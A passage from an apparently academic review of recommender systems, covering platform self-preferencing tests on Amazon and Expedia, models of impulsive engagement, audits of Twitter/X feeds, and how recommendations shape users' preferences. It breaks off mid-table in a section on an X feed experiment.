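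Greminger estimates that switching from the best ranking for users to the best one for revenue would cost users $2.90 per booking. Expedia's actual ranking cost them $10.05, so most of the loss seems to have come from poor prediction rather than the pursuit of revenue. But the comparison favors the new rankings, because the simulated users behave exactly as the model predicts. Greminger also assumes that Expedia earns the same percentage on every booking, and leaves out sponsored positions. The estimate therefore accounts for Expedia's incentive to promote expensive hotels, but not its incentive to promote hotels that pay a higher commission. The analysis is recent, but the searches it uses are more than 13 years old.

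*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Morozov, Donnelly and Kanodia, 2023) studies another experiment, in which the furniture retailer Wayfair randomly gave shoppers either its own personalised ranking or a list based on bestsellers. Personalisation led people to search more and buy more. The researchers used a model of search to infer the algorithm's objective. They found that it gave some weight to profit but still left shoppers with more surplus than the bestseller list did.

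This result shows that personalisation can help users even when the platform steers them. The steering may still harm them, because they might have gained more from a personalised ranking that ignored profit. Schleef adds that Wayfair's shoppers did not know about the experiment. Those who saw the bestseller list may have assumed it was personalised, and might have searched differently had they known it was not.

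### Amazon's brands and the missing benchmark

Amazon sells its own brands alongside other companies' products, and researchers have tried to find out whether it ranks its own too high. Chiara Farronato, Andrey Fradkin and Alexander MacKay found in 2023 that Amazon's brands appear more prominently than other products, according to Schleef. Position matters a great deal there, since shoppers stayed on the first page of results in 72.1 per cent of searches. *Recommender systems and competitive harm* (Pires, 2025) reports that a larger study by Joel Waldfogel in 2024 used more than 8 million search results from Amazon's sites in several countries.

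Prominence alone does not show bias, because shoppers may like the products. Farronato and colleagues deal with this by comparing products with similar prices, ratings and other visible features. They use a regression of the form:

position = effect of visible features + ψ × own brand + error

"Own brand" equals 1 for Amazon's products and 0 for the rest. Position 1 is the top of the list, so a negative ψ means Amazon's brands rank higher than their visible features would predict.

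However, Amazon's brands may also differ in ways that the researcher cannot see. If shoppers value fast delivery or a familiar name, and the data include neither, a ranking that serves shoppers will also produce a negative ψ. If the platform's products instead have hidden faults, the regression may miss real favouritism.

In *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2023) tested this type of regression on artificial markets where they had set the true bias. Each market had 50 products, about one in six of them the platform's own. The platform ranked products by two features that predicted sales, but the researcher could see only one. The regression gave the wrong answer in about 22 per cent of cases, and when there was no bias, it was right only 13 per cent of the time. In one comparison, the platform's products had an average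 position of 14 both when the platform strongly favoured them and when it did not favour them but they were unusually appealing. Researchers can't distinguish these two situations with a regression that omits the hidden feature.

In September 2023, the European Commission designated Amazon as a "gatekeeper", a large platform that the EU's Digital Markets Act bars from favouring its own products in rankings. Reimers and Waldfogel (2024), in a revised version of their paper, cite Waldfogel's finding that Amazon's brands then fell by 10 positions. Shoppers' tastes are unlikely to have changed so abruptly, so the fall suggests that the earlier ranking had favoured Amazon's brands. It does not show what the unbiased position was, because Amazon could have moved them down too little or too far.

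### The welfare frontier

Reimers and Waldfogel instead judge a ranking by the surplus it produces. A ranking is efficient if no other order would give users more surplus without giving sellers less. They call the set of efficient rankings the welfare frontier. Its ends are the ranking that gives users the most surplus and the one that gives sellers the most. They define a ranking as biased if favouring some products produces an outcome below the frontier.

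In the earlier example of two concerts, A gave the listener £10 and producers £6, while B gave the listener £6 and producers £12. Both are on the frontier. Suppose the service also has a concert of its own that would give the listener £5 and producers, including the service, £5. Putting it first is biased, because A would be better for both sides. Putting B first is steering and costs the listener £4, but it is not biased in this sense, because neither alternative would be better for both sides. The definition covers only waste, so a ranking can be unbiased in this sense and still be bad for users.

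To apply the idea, Reimers and Waldfogel suppose that the platform ranks products by a score:

score = κ₁ × ln(price) + κ₂ × appeal + ψ × own product

Here "appeal" is the average value of a product to users, taking account of its price but not its position. Each step down the list reduces a product's chance of being chosen, so users get the most surplus when the products with the greatest appeal come first. Setting κ₁ and ψ to zero produces this ranking. If κ₁ and κ₂ are equal and ψ is zero, the ranking very nearly maximises sellers' revenue, which is the same as their surplus if the products cost nothing to supply. The researchers estimate the three weights from the actual ranking, set ψ to zero, and calculate how much users and sellers would gain.

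They tested this on Amazon's Kindle Daily Deals, a page that promotes about 50 ebooks a day, using data from April to July 2022. Books that Amazon published had an average position of 17.5, compared with 26.5 for the others, although they sold fewer than half as many copies. Removing the estimated bias would have moved Amazon's books to an average position of 41.1. The bias reduced users' surplus by 3.3 per cent and sellers' revenue by 5.3 per cent. The loss to users is small for such a large change in position, perhaps because Amazon published only about a sixth of the books and readers could still find the others.

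Reimers and Waldfogel present these figures as an illustration of the method rather than a reliable estimate of Amazon's conduct. They had to infer sales from the books' sales ranks. They could not tell whether their data properly separated purchases from loans through Amazon's subscription service, which included nearly all of Amazon's own titles but only some of the others. They also assumed that prices would stay the same without the bias. Waldfogel later found that the relative prices of Amazon's brands did not change when the company ranked them lower, which gives this assumption some support.

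The same framework leads to a simpler check, called an outcome-based test, which compares the sales of products that the platform put in the same position. If Amazon's ebooks sell less than other ebooks at position 5, Amazon has probably placed them too high. The researcher does not need to know why readers prefer one book to another, because sales reflect those preferences. The test requires sales data and works only if a better position helps both groups of products equally. In simulations, it was wrong in only 2 per cent of cases, where it failed to detect small biases. *The Self Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* (Haupt, 2026) also favours outcome-based tests, because they check whether a platform treats its own products as it treats comparable products from others.

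The choice of test can reverse the conclusion. Reimers and Waldfogel applied both tests to Spotify's New Music Friday playlists from 2017. In the regression, Spotify appeared to place major-label songs 1.2 positions too high, given their visible features. But those songs attracted more streams than independent songs in the same position, and by this measure Spotify had placed them 4.2 positions too low.

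Both tests require the researcher to decide in advance which products the platform might favour. Reimers and Waldfogel (2025) point out in *The Efficiency Effects of Platform Ranking Regulation* that a platform's incentives can be misaligned even if it sells nothing of its own. A dummy variable for the platform's own brands would not detect favouritism towards the suppliers that paid the highest commission.

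### When the evidence comes from a biased ranking

Schleef notes that, because of the feedback loop, past purchases may themselves result from a biased ranking. This can mislead researchers who look for bias. In their regression on Kindle deals, Reimers and Waldfogel control for each book's sales in the previous year and its number of reviews. If Amazon had already been promoting its own books, that promotion would have inflated their sales and review counts. Using these figures to control for appeal would then underestimate the bias.

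Shuffling the list at random separates the effect of a hotel's current position from that of its quality, but the hotel keeps the reviews and reputation it gained from earlier rankings. Removing the influence of past rankings would require knowing what people would have bought, and how they would have rated it, if the platform had ranked everything differently for years.

### Where each method needs stable preferences

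Even with perfect data on past rankings, each method relies on tastes staying the same at a particular step.

| Method | Step that needs stable preferences |
|---|---|
| **Film experiment** | Using demand measured under random orders to value orders that households never saw |
| **Expedia and Wayfair models** | Inferring tastes from searches and purchases under some rankings, then applying them to others |
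| **Regression with an own-brand dummy** | Treating ratings, reviews and past sales as signs of a taste that the ranking did not create |
| **Outcome-based test** | Treating sales at a given position as a measure of how much users value a product |
| **Welfare frontier** | Keeping each product's appeal the same when its position changes |

Unusually, Zhang and colleagues check the assumption. Premium subscribers could "like" films, and the researchers found no sign that a film's position affected how many likes it received. They take this as some evidence that the experiment did not change people's tastes. The evidence is weak because the estimates are very imprecise. For the first two positions, they are compatible with likes more than halving or more than doubling. A month in a prominent position is also much shorter than the years people spend using a recommender.

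An outcome-based test could miss such a change completely, like the auditor in the earlier example of background music. Once people have come to prefer the items a platform promoted, those items sell as well as others in the same position.

The film experiment raises another problem, which would exist even if tastes never changed. Households were less deterred by a high price when a film was on the left of the screen. Estimating value from a demand curve implies that the same film was worth more to them in that position. If prominence only made people less careful about the price, some of the surplus the researchers measured did not benefit households.

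## Users whose choices conflict with their own goals

People act against their own goals when they spend more than they meant to because a film is prominent on the screen. A person's preferences are inconsistent if they conflict at one time, as when someone wants to go to sleep and also wants to watch one more video. Tastes that change over months are a separate problem. When preferences conflict, a platform's logs record only the one the person acted on.

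Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to the host of a party. A guest empties a bowl of crisps, and the host, who only wants to please, refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have been hoping that somebody would take them away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could have refilled it without worrying. To isolate the harm of misreading users, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform aims only to make its users better off, not to make a profit.

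### A model with two selves

In the model, a user watches items one after another. A considered self decides whether to open the app and would like to leave at a sensible time, while an impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. Four numbers describe what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to the considered self, for as long as its interest lasts.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do with the time.
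- q is the chance, after each item, that the considered interest continues.
- p is the chance that an item carries the user on to the next one by impulse, before the considered self can decide.

Kleinberg and colleagues call q the "span" of the content and p its "moreishness".

A session has two phases. The first lasts as long as the considered interest does. On average, this is 1/(1 − q) items, or 10 items if q is 0.9. For each item, the user gains v and gives up W, so the average net gain over the phase is (v − W)/(1 − q). Impulse makes no difference in this phase, because the considered self would have stayed anyway.

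In the second phase, the user has had enough but can leave only after an item that fails to trigger the impulse. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. They are worth nothing to the considered self, and each still costs W. Adding the two phases gives:

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The considered self knows about this weakness and opens the app only if the expected utility is positive. The table shows invented cases with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

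| | q | p | Items per session | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No impulse** | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| **Some impulse** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| **Strong impulse** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| **Longer interest, no impulse** | 0.93 | 0 | 14 | 7 |

The last two rows have the same session length, but the user gains seven times as much in one as in the other. A platform that measures only session length cannot tell them apart, and if it treats long sessions as a sign of satisfaction, it will count both as equally satisfying.

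Suppose the platform keeps making its content more moreish. Sessions grow from 10 items towards 15, which looks like steady improvement. At p = 5/6 the user's utility reaches zero, and beyond that the user stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues use this to explain why some of the heaviest users suddenly go "cold turkey" and delete their accounts. They prove that, when only p varies, the version with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

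A platform that sells advertising would also prefer 14 items to 10, so it may choose the same ranking as the mistaken host.

### When engagement is a good guide

Longer sessions can be worse for users even when impulse plays no part. Someone who wants to mend a tap may find one short video that explains it, or a long series that eventually does. Suppose a platform switches from videos with v = 1.5 and q = 0.9 to a series with v = 1.2 and q = 0.95, and p is zero in both cases. Sessions double from 10 items to 20, but utility falls from 5 to 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can be worse for the user than the best content only if it is more moreish, or if it holds the user's interest for longer but gives less value per item.

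Moreish content isn't always bad, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable. Suppose v rises with p as v = 1.5 + 0.4p, while q stays at 0.9. Utility then rises from 5 at p = 0 to 6 at p = 0.5, before falling to 4.2 at p = 0.8 and to zero at about p = 0.9. Up to p = 0.5, a platform that increased engagement would also help its users. If no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

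So the platform needs to know which kind of content it has. One clue is how many people visit at all. In the earlier example, suppose the value of users' alternatives, W, is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. As the content becomes more moreish, users with better alternatives stop visiting first.

| p | Share of users who visit | Items per visit | Items per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 100% | 10 | 1,000 |
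| **0.5** | 86% | 11 | 950 |
| **0.8** | 57% | 14 | 800 |

A team would report 40 per cent growth if it measured only the sessions of people who turned up, but a 20 per cent fall if it measured the whole user base.

The platform could also detect the harm by asking people how satisfied they were and comparing the answers between two versions of the service. Comparing sessions of different lengths would be misleading. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.9, sessions of 10 items leave the user worse off by 0.3 on average, while sessions of 30 items leave them better off by 4.4, because in most of the very long sessions the user was really interested. Longer sessions would therefore look better, even though raising p from 0 to 0.8 cut average utility from 5 to 1.

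Design changes offer further evidence. If a platform inserts a suggested break and many people leave as soon as they reach it, they were probably staying on impulse. If automatic play increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues extend the model to a menu of several items, any of which may tempt the user. If each item independently has a 20 per cent chance of doing so, at least one of five will tempt the user 67 per cent of the time. A wider menu therefore offers better options, but users are less likely to choose among them deliberately. In most of their examples, the menu that maximises engagement is wider than the one that is best for the user.

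### Evidence that people overuse social media

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested whether people use their phones more than they would choose to in advance. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also set a daily limit for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people could not override it immediately.

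The limits participants set on their own phone use reduced their time on the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. Nobody paid them to set limits, yet 78 per cent set ones that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. On average, participants were willing to give up $4.20 for three weeks' access to the limit-setting feature. People with perfectly consistent preferences would have no reason to pay for it, because they could put the phone down without it.

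In their most quoted result, Allcott and colleagues give a larger estimate, attributing 48 minutes a day, or 31 per cent of use, to self-control problems. To get from 22 minutes to 48, they use a model in which heavy use today makes people want more tomorrow, so a lapse has lasting effects. The larger figure depends on assumptions about how quickly habits fade and how demand responds, whereas the 22 minutes comes directly from the experiment. Brookings' *Digital addiction*, a June 2026 policy brief by the same three economists, repeats the estimate of about a third, still based on the 2020 experiment.

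The participants volunteered for a study of screen time early in the pandemic, and the surveys encouraged them to set limits that matched their ideal use. Allcott and colleagues expect that simply offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. But when they reweighted the sample to resemble the American population more closely, the estimated effect of self-control problems increased.

Participants in the control group also underestimated their future use by about 4 per cent, even after a reminder of how much they had used the apps recently. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users foresee their own behaviour and so never visit at a loss. If p is 0.84 in the earlier example, the average session lasts 15.25 items and the user loses 0.25. A user who underestimates the length by 4 per cent expects to gain about 0.4, and so keeps coming back. The threat of quitting therefore protects users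 less than it does in the model.

The experiment measured time spent, so it did not isolate the effect of ranking. People might overuse an app even with a simple chronological feed, and web browsers don't have a feed of their own. To find out what a recommender contributes, researchers have to compare what it shows with what people say they want to see.

### An audit of Twitter's ranking

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views, especially in large volumes, mostly reflect fast, emotional reactions, so recommendation algorithms learn what people react to rather than what they would choose on reflection.

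This is difficult to show on a real service. If a feed is full of angry posts, the user may have chosen to follow angry people. Even if the algorithm selects the angriest posts from the accounts a user follows, the user may want those posts and have no setting to request them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, addressed both possibilities by collecting two timelines for each user and asking about every tweet in them.

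The researchers recruited 806 American users of Twitter, now X, in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and, for each one, reported the emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

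The table shows the difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones in standard deviations, a unit based on how much answers varied within the chronological timeline. Differences of about 0.2 are usually considered small, and about 0.5 moderate.

| | Algorithm compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| **Anger expressed by the author** | +0.47 |
| **Hostility to a political out-group** | +0.24 |
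| **Reader's feelings about their own out-group** | −0.17 |
| **Reader wants to see such tweets, all topics** | +0.06 |
| **Reader wants to see such tweets, political only** | −0.18 |

Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly more than the chronological ones, which is evidence that engagement gives a platform some information about what users want. For political tweets, however, users said they wanted the algorithm's choices less. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the service, which was the measure it was built to improve.

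Milli and colleagues then simulated a third timeline. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty tweets they had for each person. This timeline contained less anger and less partisan content than the one Twitter's algorithm produced, and it made readers happier.

It also contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Almost all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Milli and colleagues avoided most of this problem by breaking ties in favor of the less hostile tweet, but that rule adds a social goal to the user's own preferences.

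Twitter had already selected about half of the tweets in the pool for engagement, so civil posts from the other side may have been scarce. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. And the chronological timeline reflects the algorithm as well as deliberate choice, since people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

### What users value and what they reply to

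A more recent study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), examined whether X's algorithm promoted posts that expressed the values its users held. In September and October 2024, the researchers collected feeds from 715 American users and asked them about their basic values, such as caring, tradition and security. They then used a language model to label the values each post expressed.

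Agreement was measured with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists are in the same order, −1 if one reverses the other and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.30 between users' values and the posts of the accounts they followed, but −0.15 between their values and the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts. Users had chosen accounts that broadly matched their values, but the algorithm tended to promote the posts that matched those values less.

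Replies may explain much of this. The posts that participants liked or reposted tended to match their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was about 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, presumably because people often reply to disagree. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of recorded engagement, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The invented posts A and B in the first section show how a weight like this can put an argument at the top of a feed.

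The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the figure for Republicans was slightly positive. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to and so receive more of them. They have not tested this experimentally, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people. If the explanation is right, X could reduce the mismatch without a new theory of what users want, because it chooses how much weight to give replies and could give them less.

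Participants overestimated how well the algorithm matched their values. This makes dissatisfied users less likely to pressure the platform to change by leaving.

### What people say they want from the news

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight different posts of the same kinds, based on how much they wanted such content in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but did not engage with them any more than with low-quality ones.

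The researchers counted a gap if someone engaged with low-quality news after giving that category no more than one of their ten coins. Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 showed a gap. The threshold is generous, since someone who gives a category one coin is still asking for a little of it. The researchers excluded the four people without a gap because they wanted to know how people explain the gap rather than how common it is.

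In interviews, 20 participants built a news feed from 15 posts for one of three fictional users: a liberal activist, an undecided "free thinker" or a young conservative. Kim and colleagues compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by Facebook engagement. The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, and they put more trustworthy sources at the top.

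Four participants built feeds much like the engagement feed. Two did it on purpose, because they imagined themselves as a company that wanted to keep people on the site. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but did not know which sources were reliable, so better access to their considered preferences would not have been enough.

The participants' feeds leaned left on average, in line with their own politics, but contained about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement feed. In Milli and colleagues' audit, ranking by stated preference instead left users with fewer tweets from the other political side. The difference may arise because Milli and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see themselves, while Kim and colleagues asked what somebody else ought to see. People may well recommend a balanced mix of views to others that they would not choose for themselves.

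How a platform asks users what they want also affects how useful their answers are. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants described what they wanted in an interview, and the researchers built feeds from their answers. They preferred these feeds to a baseline 48 per cent of the time, preferred the baseline 29 per cent of the time, and otherwise had no preference. Participants who instead specified their feeds through structured manual settings preferred them 33 per cent of the time and the baseline 28 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Many people seem able to explain what they want in conversation but unable to translate it into settings.

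Companies already use some survey answers in their rankings, as Meta does for Reels. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), a report on a workshop with staff from several large platforms, states that more than one platform had found a correlation between long-term retention and predicted answers to at least one survey about individual items. Not every survey showed this correlation, and the report identifies no clear public evidence for it. If the correlation is real, a commercial platform has some business reason to satisfy users' considered preferences, at least where unhappy users eventually leave.

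### Whether the considered self is always right

All of this favors a person's considered preferences over their impulses. Kleinberg and colleagues do this explicitly, treating the considered preferences as the person's "actual" preferences and impulse as an obstacle to them. There are several reasons to doubt this view.

People may not have a consistent set of underlying preferences to consult. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with correct reasoning. In their view, this assumes that each person has an inner rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues' model makes a similar assumption, that there is a definite point at which the user would, on reflection,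 want to stop. But many people who open an app have no particular number of videos in mind. One of Kim and colleagues' participants doubted that most users have strong preferences about news, and another thought that the same person might want different politics on different days.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends the idea of correcting preferences without assuming an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. Someone who intends to sleep by eleven, believes another video will prevent it and watches anyway has attitudes that do not fit together, and we can say so without assuming they have a wiser inner self. This seems right, but it doesn't tell us which attitude should change, since the viewer could also become consistent by giving up the bedtime.

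Stated preferences may also be aspirational. People may tell a researcher that they want science and balanced news because they would like to be that sort of person, or because it sounds good. This is partly why economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say. A study of the DVD rental service Quickflix found that customers did not watch films in the order they had queued them. They could have lacked the willpower to watch a worthy film when it arrived, but it is equally possible that they had never much wanted to see it.

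The limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment are better evidence of people's aspirations than survey answers, because people gave up money for them and kept them for weeks. Participants with limits also said they were less likely to lose sleep because of their phones or use them for longer than they intended.

The effects on well-being are less clear. The researchers also paid some participants, chosen at random regardless of whether they could set limits, $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks. These participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day and reported better concentration, but the changes in their happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression were not statistically significant.

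The remaining doubt is whether impulsive pleasure should count for nothing. The model assigns no value to items that the user watches on impulse after the considered interest has ended. In the case with strong impulse, the user watches four such items. If the pleasure from each is instead valued at h, total utility is 5 − 4(1 − h).

| Value of impulsive pleasure per item (h) | Utility at p = 0.8 |
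|---|---|
| **0** | 1 |
| **0.5** | 3 |
| **1** | 5 |
| **1.2** | 5.8 |

If h is 1, the extra videos are as good as whatever the user would otherwise have done, and moreish content does no harm. If h is above 1, moreish content makes the user better off, and a user who deletes the app because they disapprove of their own habits may be making a mistake. Someone who laughs at silly videos for an hour and later thinks they should have read a book has not necessarily wasted the hour. The value of h cannot be determined from session data.

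This does not mean that platforms should go back to trusting engagement. That would assume that h is at least 1 for every item, which is also a judgement about welfare, and a less plausible one. People who stay up scrolling often report that they weren't enjoying it. A modest conclusion is that neither behaviour nor survey answers are sufficient evidence of welfare alone, and a conflict between them is a reason to investigate. What to count when they conflict is part of the broader question of welfare criteria.

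### Recommending something the user will choose

A platform that accepts the considered self's judgement still should not simply recommend whatever that self approves of. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) describe how one of them joined Netflix when it still posted DVDs and ordered "Lawrence of Arabia", which lasts nearly four hours. That person returned the disc unwatched four months later and finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight.

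In their model, each item has an enrichment value, which is what the user gets from it, and a temptation value, which affects only the choice. The user picks whichever available option has the highest score:

score = w × enrichment + (1 − w) × temptation

Here w is the weight of enrichment at the moment of choice. The options include something outside the platform, such as another app. The table uses invented values and sets w to 0.3.

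| | Enrichment | Temptation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Long documentary** | 10 | 2 | 4.4 |
| **Good thriller** | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |
| **Reality show** | 2 | 10 | 7.6 |
| **Scrolling through another app** | 1 | 9 | 6.6 |

A platform that maximises the chance of a view recommends the reality show, and the user gets 2. If the platform recommends only the documentary, the user scrolls instead and gets 1. The best single recommendation is the thriller, which is just tempting enough to beat scrolling and gives the user 7. If the platform added the reality show to the list, the user would pick that instead and get 2.

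The best recommendation also depends on the alternatives. On a long flight with little else to do, the documentary is the best choice and the user gets 10. If the alternative is revising for an exam, with an enrichment of 12 and a temptation of 1, its score is only 4.3. Even the documentary would then distract the user from something better, so the platform should recommend nothing, which few companies that depend on advertising would want to do.

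Anwar and colleagues prove that, with full information, a platform serves the user best by recommending in each round the item with the highest expected enrichment, after allowing for the chance that the user will do something else. In practice the platform must estimate enrichment and temptation from choices and ratings. They assume that users are more thoughtful when they rate items than when they choose them, but that temptation still affects their ratings. If enrichment had a weight of 0.5 in ratings, the thriller would get 7 while the documentary and the reality show would both get 6. A platform that took these ratings at face value would treat the last two as equally good for the user. In simulations and in tests with film ratings from the MovieLens website, their method did better than recommenders that relied on choices alone or recommended only the most enriching items.

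The model partly avoids the dispute about the considered self, because enrichment can stand for whatever the user truly wants, including pleasure. But someone still has to decide what the ratings measure before anyone can use the method. The model also fits social feeds less well than services where people choose a film or a long video, because in a feed, seeing a post and consuming it are almost the same thing.

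### What it costs users to train an algorithm

Users who dislike what an algorithm offers can try to solve the problem themselves by ignoring its recommendations until they improve. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* calculates how much of a burden this is for a listener who wants calm music for work but gets carried away by a favourite singer. The listener decides deliberately whether to start listening to what the service offers, but impulse determines how long they listen. The algorithm maximises listening time, so it recommends the singer.

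Suppose that calm music is worth 10 to the listener each time and the singer 8. (The figures are invented.) The listener can accept the singer and get 8 every time. Or they can refuse once, get nothing, and receive calm music from then on. Over n rounds, refusing gives 10(n − 1) and accepting gives 8n, so refusing pays only if the listener looks more than 5 rounds ahead. In general, the critical horizon is:

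value of preferred item / (value of preferred item − value of tempting item)

If the singer were worth 9, the horizon would be 10 rounds. The closer the tempting item is in value to the preferred one, the further ahead people must look before correcting the algorithm benefits them. Listeners who don't look that far ahead accept the singer every time, and the algorithm keeps recommending the singer. Their behaviour makes them look content, although they would prefer something else.

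This threshold applies when the singer is popular enough with other users for the algorithm to recommend by default. Listeners with unusual tastes therefore bear a burden that listeners with common tastes do not.

A button for expressing disinterest can reduce how much the listener gives up. Suppose that clicking it takes 1 unit of effort, and that the singer holds the listener for twice as long as calm music does. The listener can click the button and still accept the singer just under half the time, for a first-round payoff of about 4 − 1 = 3 instead of 0. The critical horizon falls from 5 rounds to 3.5. The button works because clicking it takes effort and brings no direct benefit, so only people who want a change have a reason to click.

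The calculation optimistically assumes that listeners know what each kind of music is worth to them, and that the algorithm already has an accurate model of how people with different tastes behave, so that one refusal can be enough to change its recommendations. A real listener may have to skip the singer many times before that happens, without knowing whether the next skip will work.

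## How recommendations change what users want

The listener who skips a favourite singer to get calm music for work has conflicting but stable preferences. If they instead listen to the singer's songs each time the service recommends them, after several months they might come to find calm music dull. The service's recommendations would then have changed the preferences an economist needs to judge those recommendations.

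### Endogenous preferences

Preferences are endogenous if they depend on the recommendations under evaluation. Let v(x, I, h) be the value a person places on item x when they have information I and have received a history of recommendations h. Their preferences are endogenous if, for some item and two histories that the platform could have given them:

v(x, I, h) ≠ v(x, I, h′)

The information is the same on both sides, because someone who only finds out more about jazz has not changed their taste.

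A preference shift is a change in a person's tastes over time. Preferences are endogenous to a recommender if they would have been different had it shown the person different things. Either can happen without the other. Teenagers' tastes shift even without a recommender. A listener who would have moved on to jazz by now may still love pop because the service never played anything else, so their taste is endogenous even though it has not shifted.

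Most recommender systems do not account for the possibility that recommendations change what users want. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) point out in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* that standard collaborative filtering assumes a user's rating of an item never changes. Such a system can alter users' preferences even if nobody designed it to, and whether a platform would profit from doing so on purpose is a separate question.

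### One listener, five explanations

Suppose a service plays jazz to a pop listener for a month, and the listener then starts choosing jazz. The simplest explanation is that the listener has learned that certain musicians exist, or that they are better than expected.

Recommendations can also change what users want through habit. Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* traces this idea to the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, who argued in 1988 that experience of a good can build up "consumption capital", which makes the good more enjoyable in future. On this account, a listener enjoys the hundredth hour of jazz more than the first because the earlier hours built up their capacity to enjoy it.

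The listener may also be anchoring on the recommendation, so that a displayed figure such as "95 per cent match" pulls their judgement towards it. Or their outlook may have changed. In Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues' *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A listener who comes to think of music as a craft might admire a long solo that used to bore them. In this theory, people also differ in "mindset flexibility", which is how much weight they give to the worldview they expect to have later, rather than their present one, when they evaluate future outcomes.

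Finally, the listener may have followed a dozen jazz musicians during the month. Their feed now contains more jazz, so they play more of it, though they enjoy each song exactly as much as before.

The service's logs could look the same in all five cases. Other observations would help to tell them apart.

| Explanation | What has changed | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning** | Beliefs about jazz | A good review or a short sample has much the same effect as a month of listening |
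| **Habit** | Enjoyment of jazz | Enjoyment grows with each week of listening and fades after a long break |
| **Anchoring** | The judgement made when a rating is on display | A random rating moves the judgement, and hiding the rating removes the effect |
| **Changed outlook** | The standards used to judge music | The listener also revises their opinion of old favourites that the service never played |
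| **Followed accounts** | The supply of jazz | Plays fall if the follows are removed, while ratings of the same songs stay the same |

Habit and a changed outlook fit the definition of endogenous preferences. Learning does not, since it changes what users know. Following more musicians does not fit either, because it changes what the listener sees rather than what they value. Anchoring is a borderline case, because it may change only what people report.

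People's choices can change a lot as they learn what they like, even if their tastes stay the same. Suppose that 100 listeners value pop at 6 and expect to value jazz at 5. Half would actually value jazz at 8 and half at 2, so their expectations are right on average. Nobody chooses jazz at first. After a month of hearing it, 50 of them do, but the group's average value for jazz is still 5 and nobody's taste has changed. If the average rose to 7 instead, either the group had been too pessimistic about jazz or some listeners had acquired a taste for it. Researchers therefore need to ask people in advance how much they expect to like something, because a platform's logs do not record expectations.

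### What X's algorithm did to political opinions

The strongest evidence that a feed can change its users comes from an experiment on X, although it measured political opinions rather than tastes. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran the experiment in the summer of 2023 without the company's involvement, and reported it in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). At the time, users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts they followed. The polling company YouGov recruited active American users. Of these, 76 per cent already used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24 per cent used the chronological one.

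The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some people therefore switched the algorithm on, some switched it off, and the rest kept the feed they already used. Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, about 85 per cent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

The table shows the effect of each switch, in standard deviations, compared with people who started on the same feed and stayed there. An asterisk marks results that are statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

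| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
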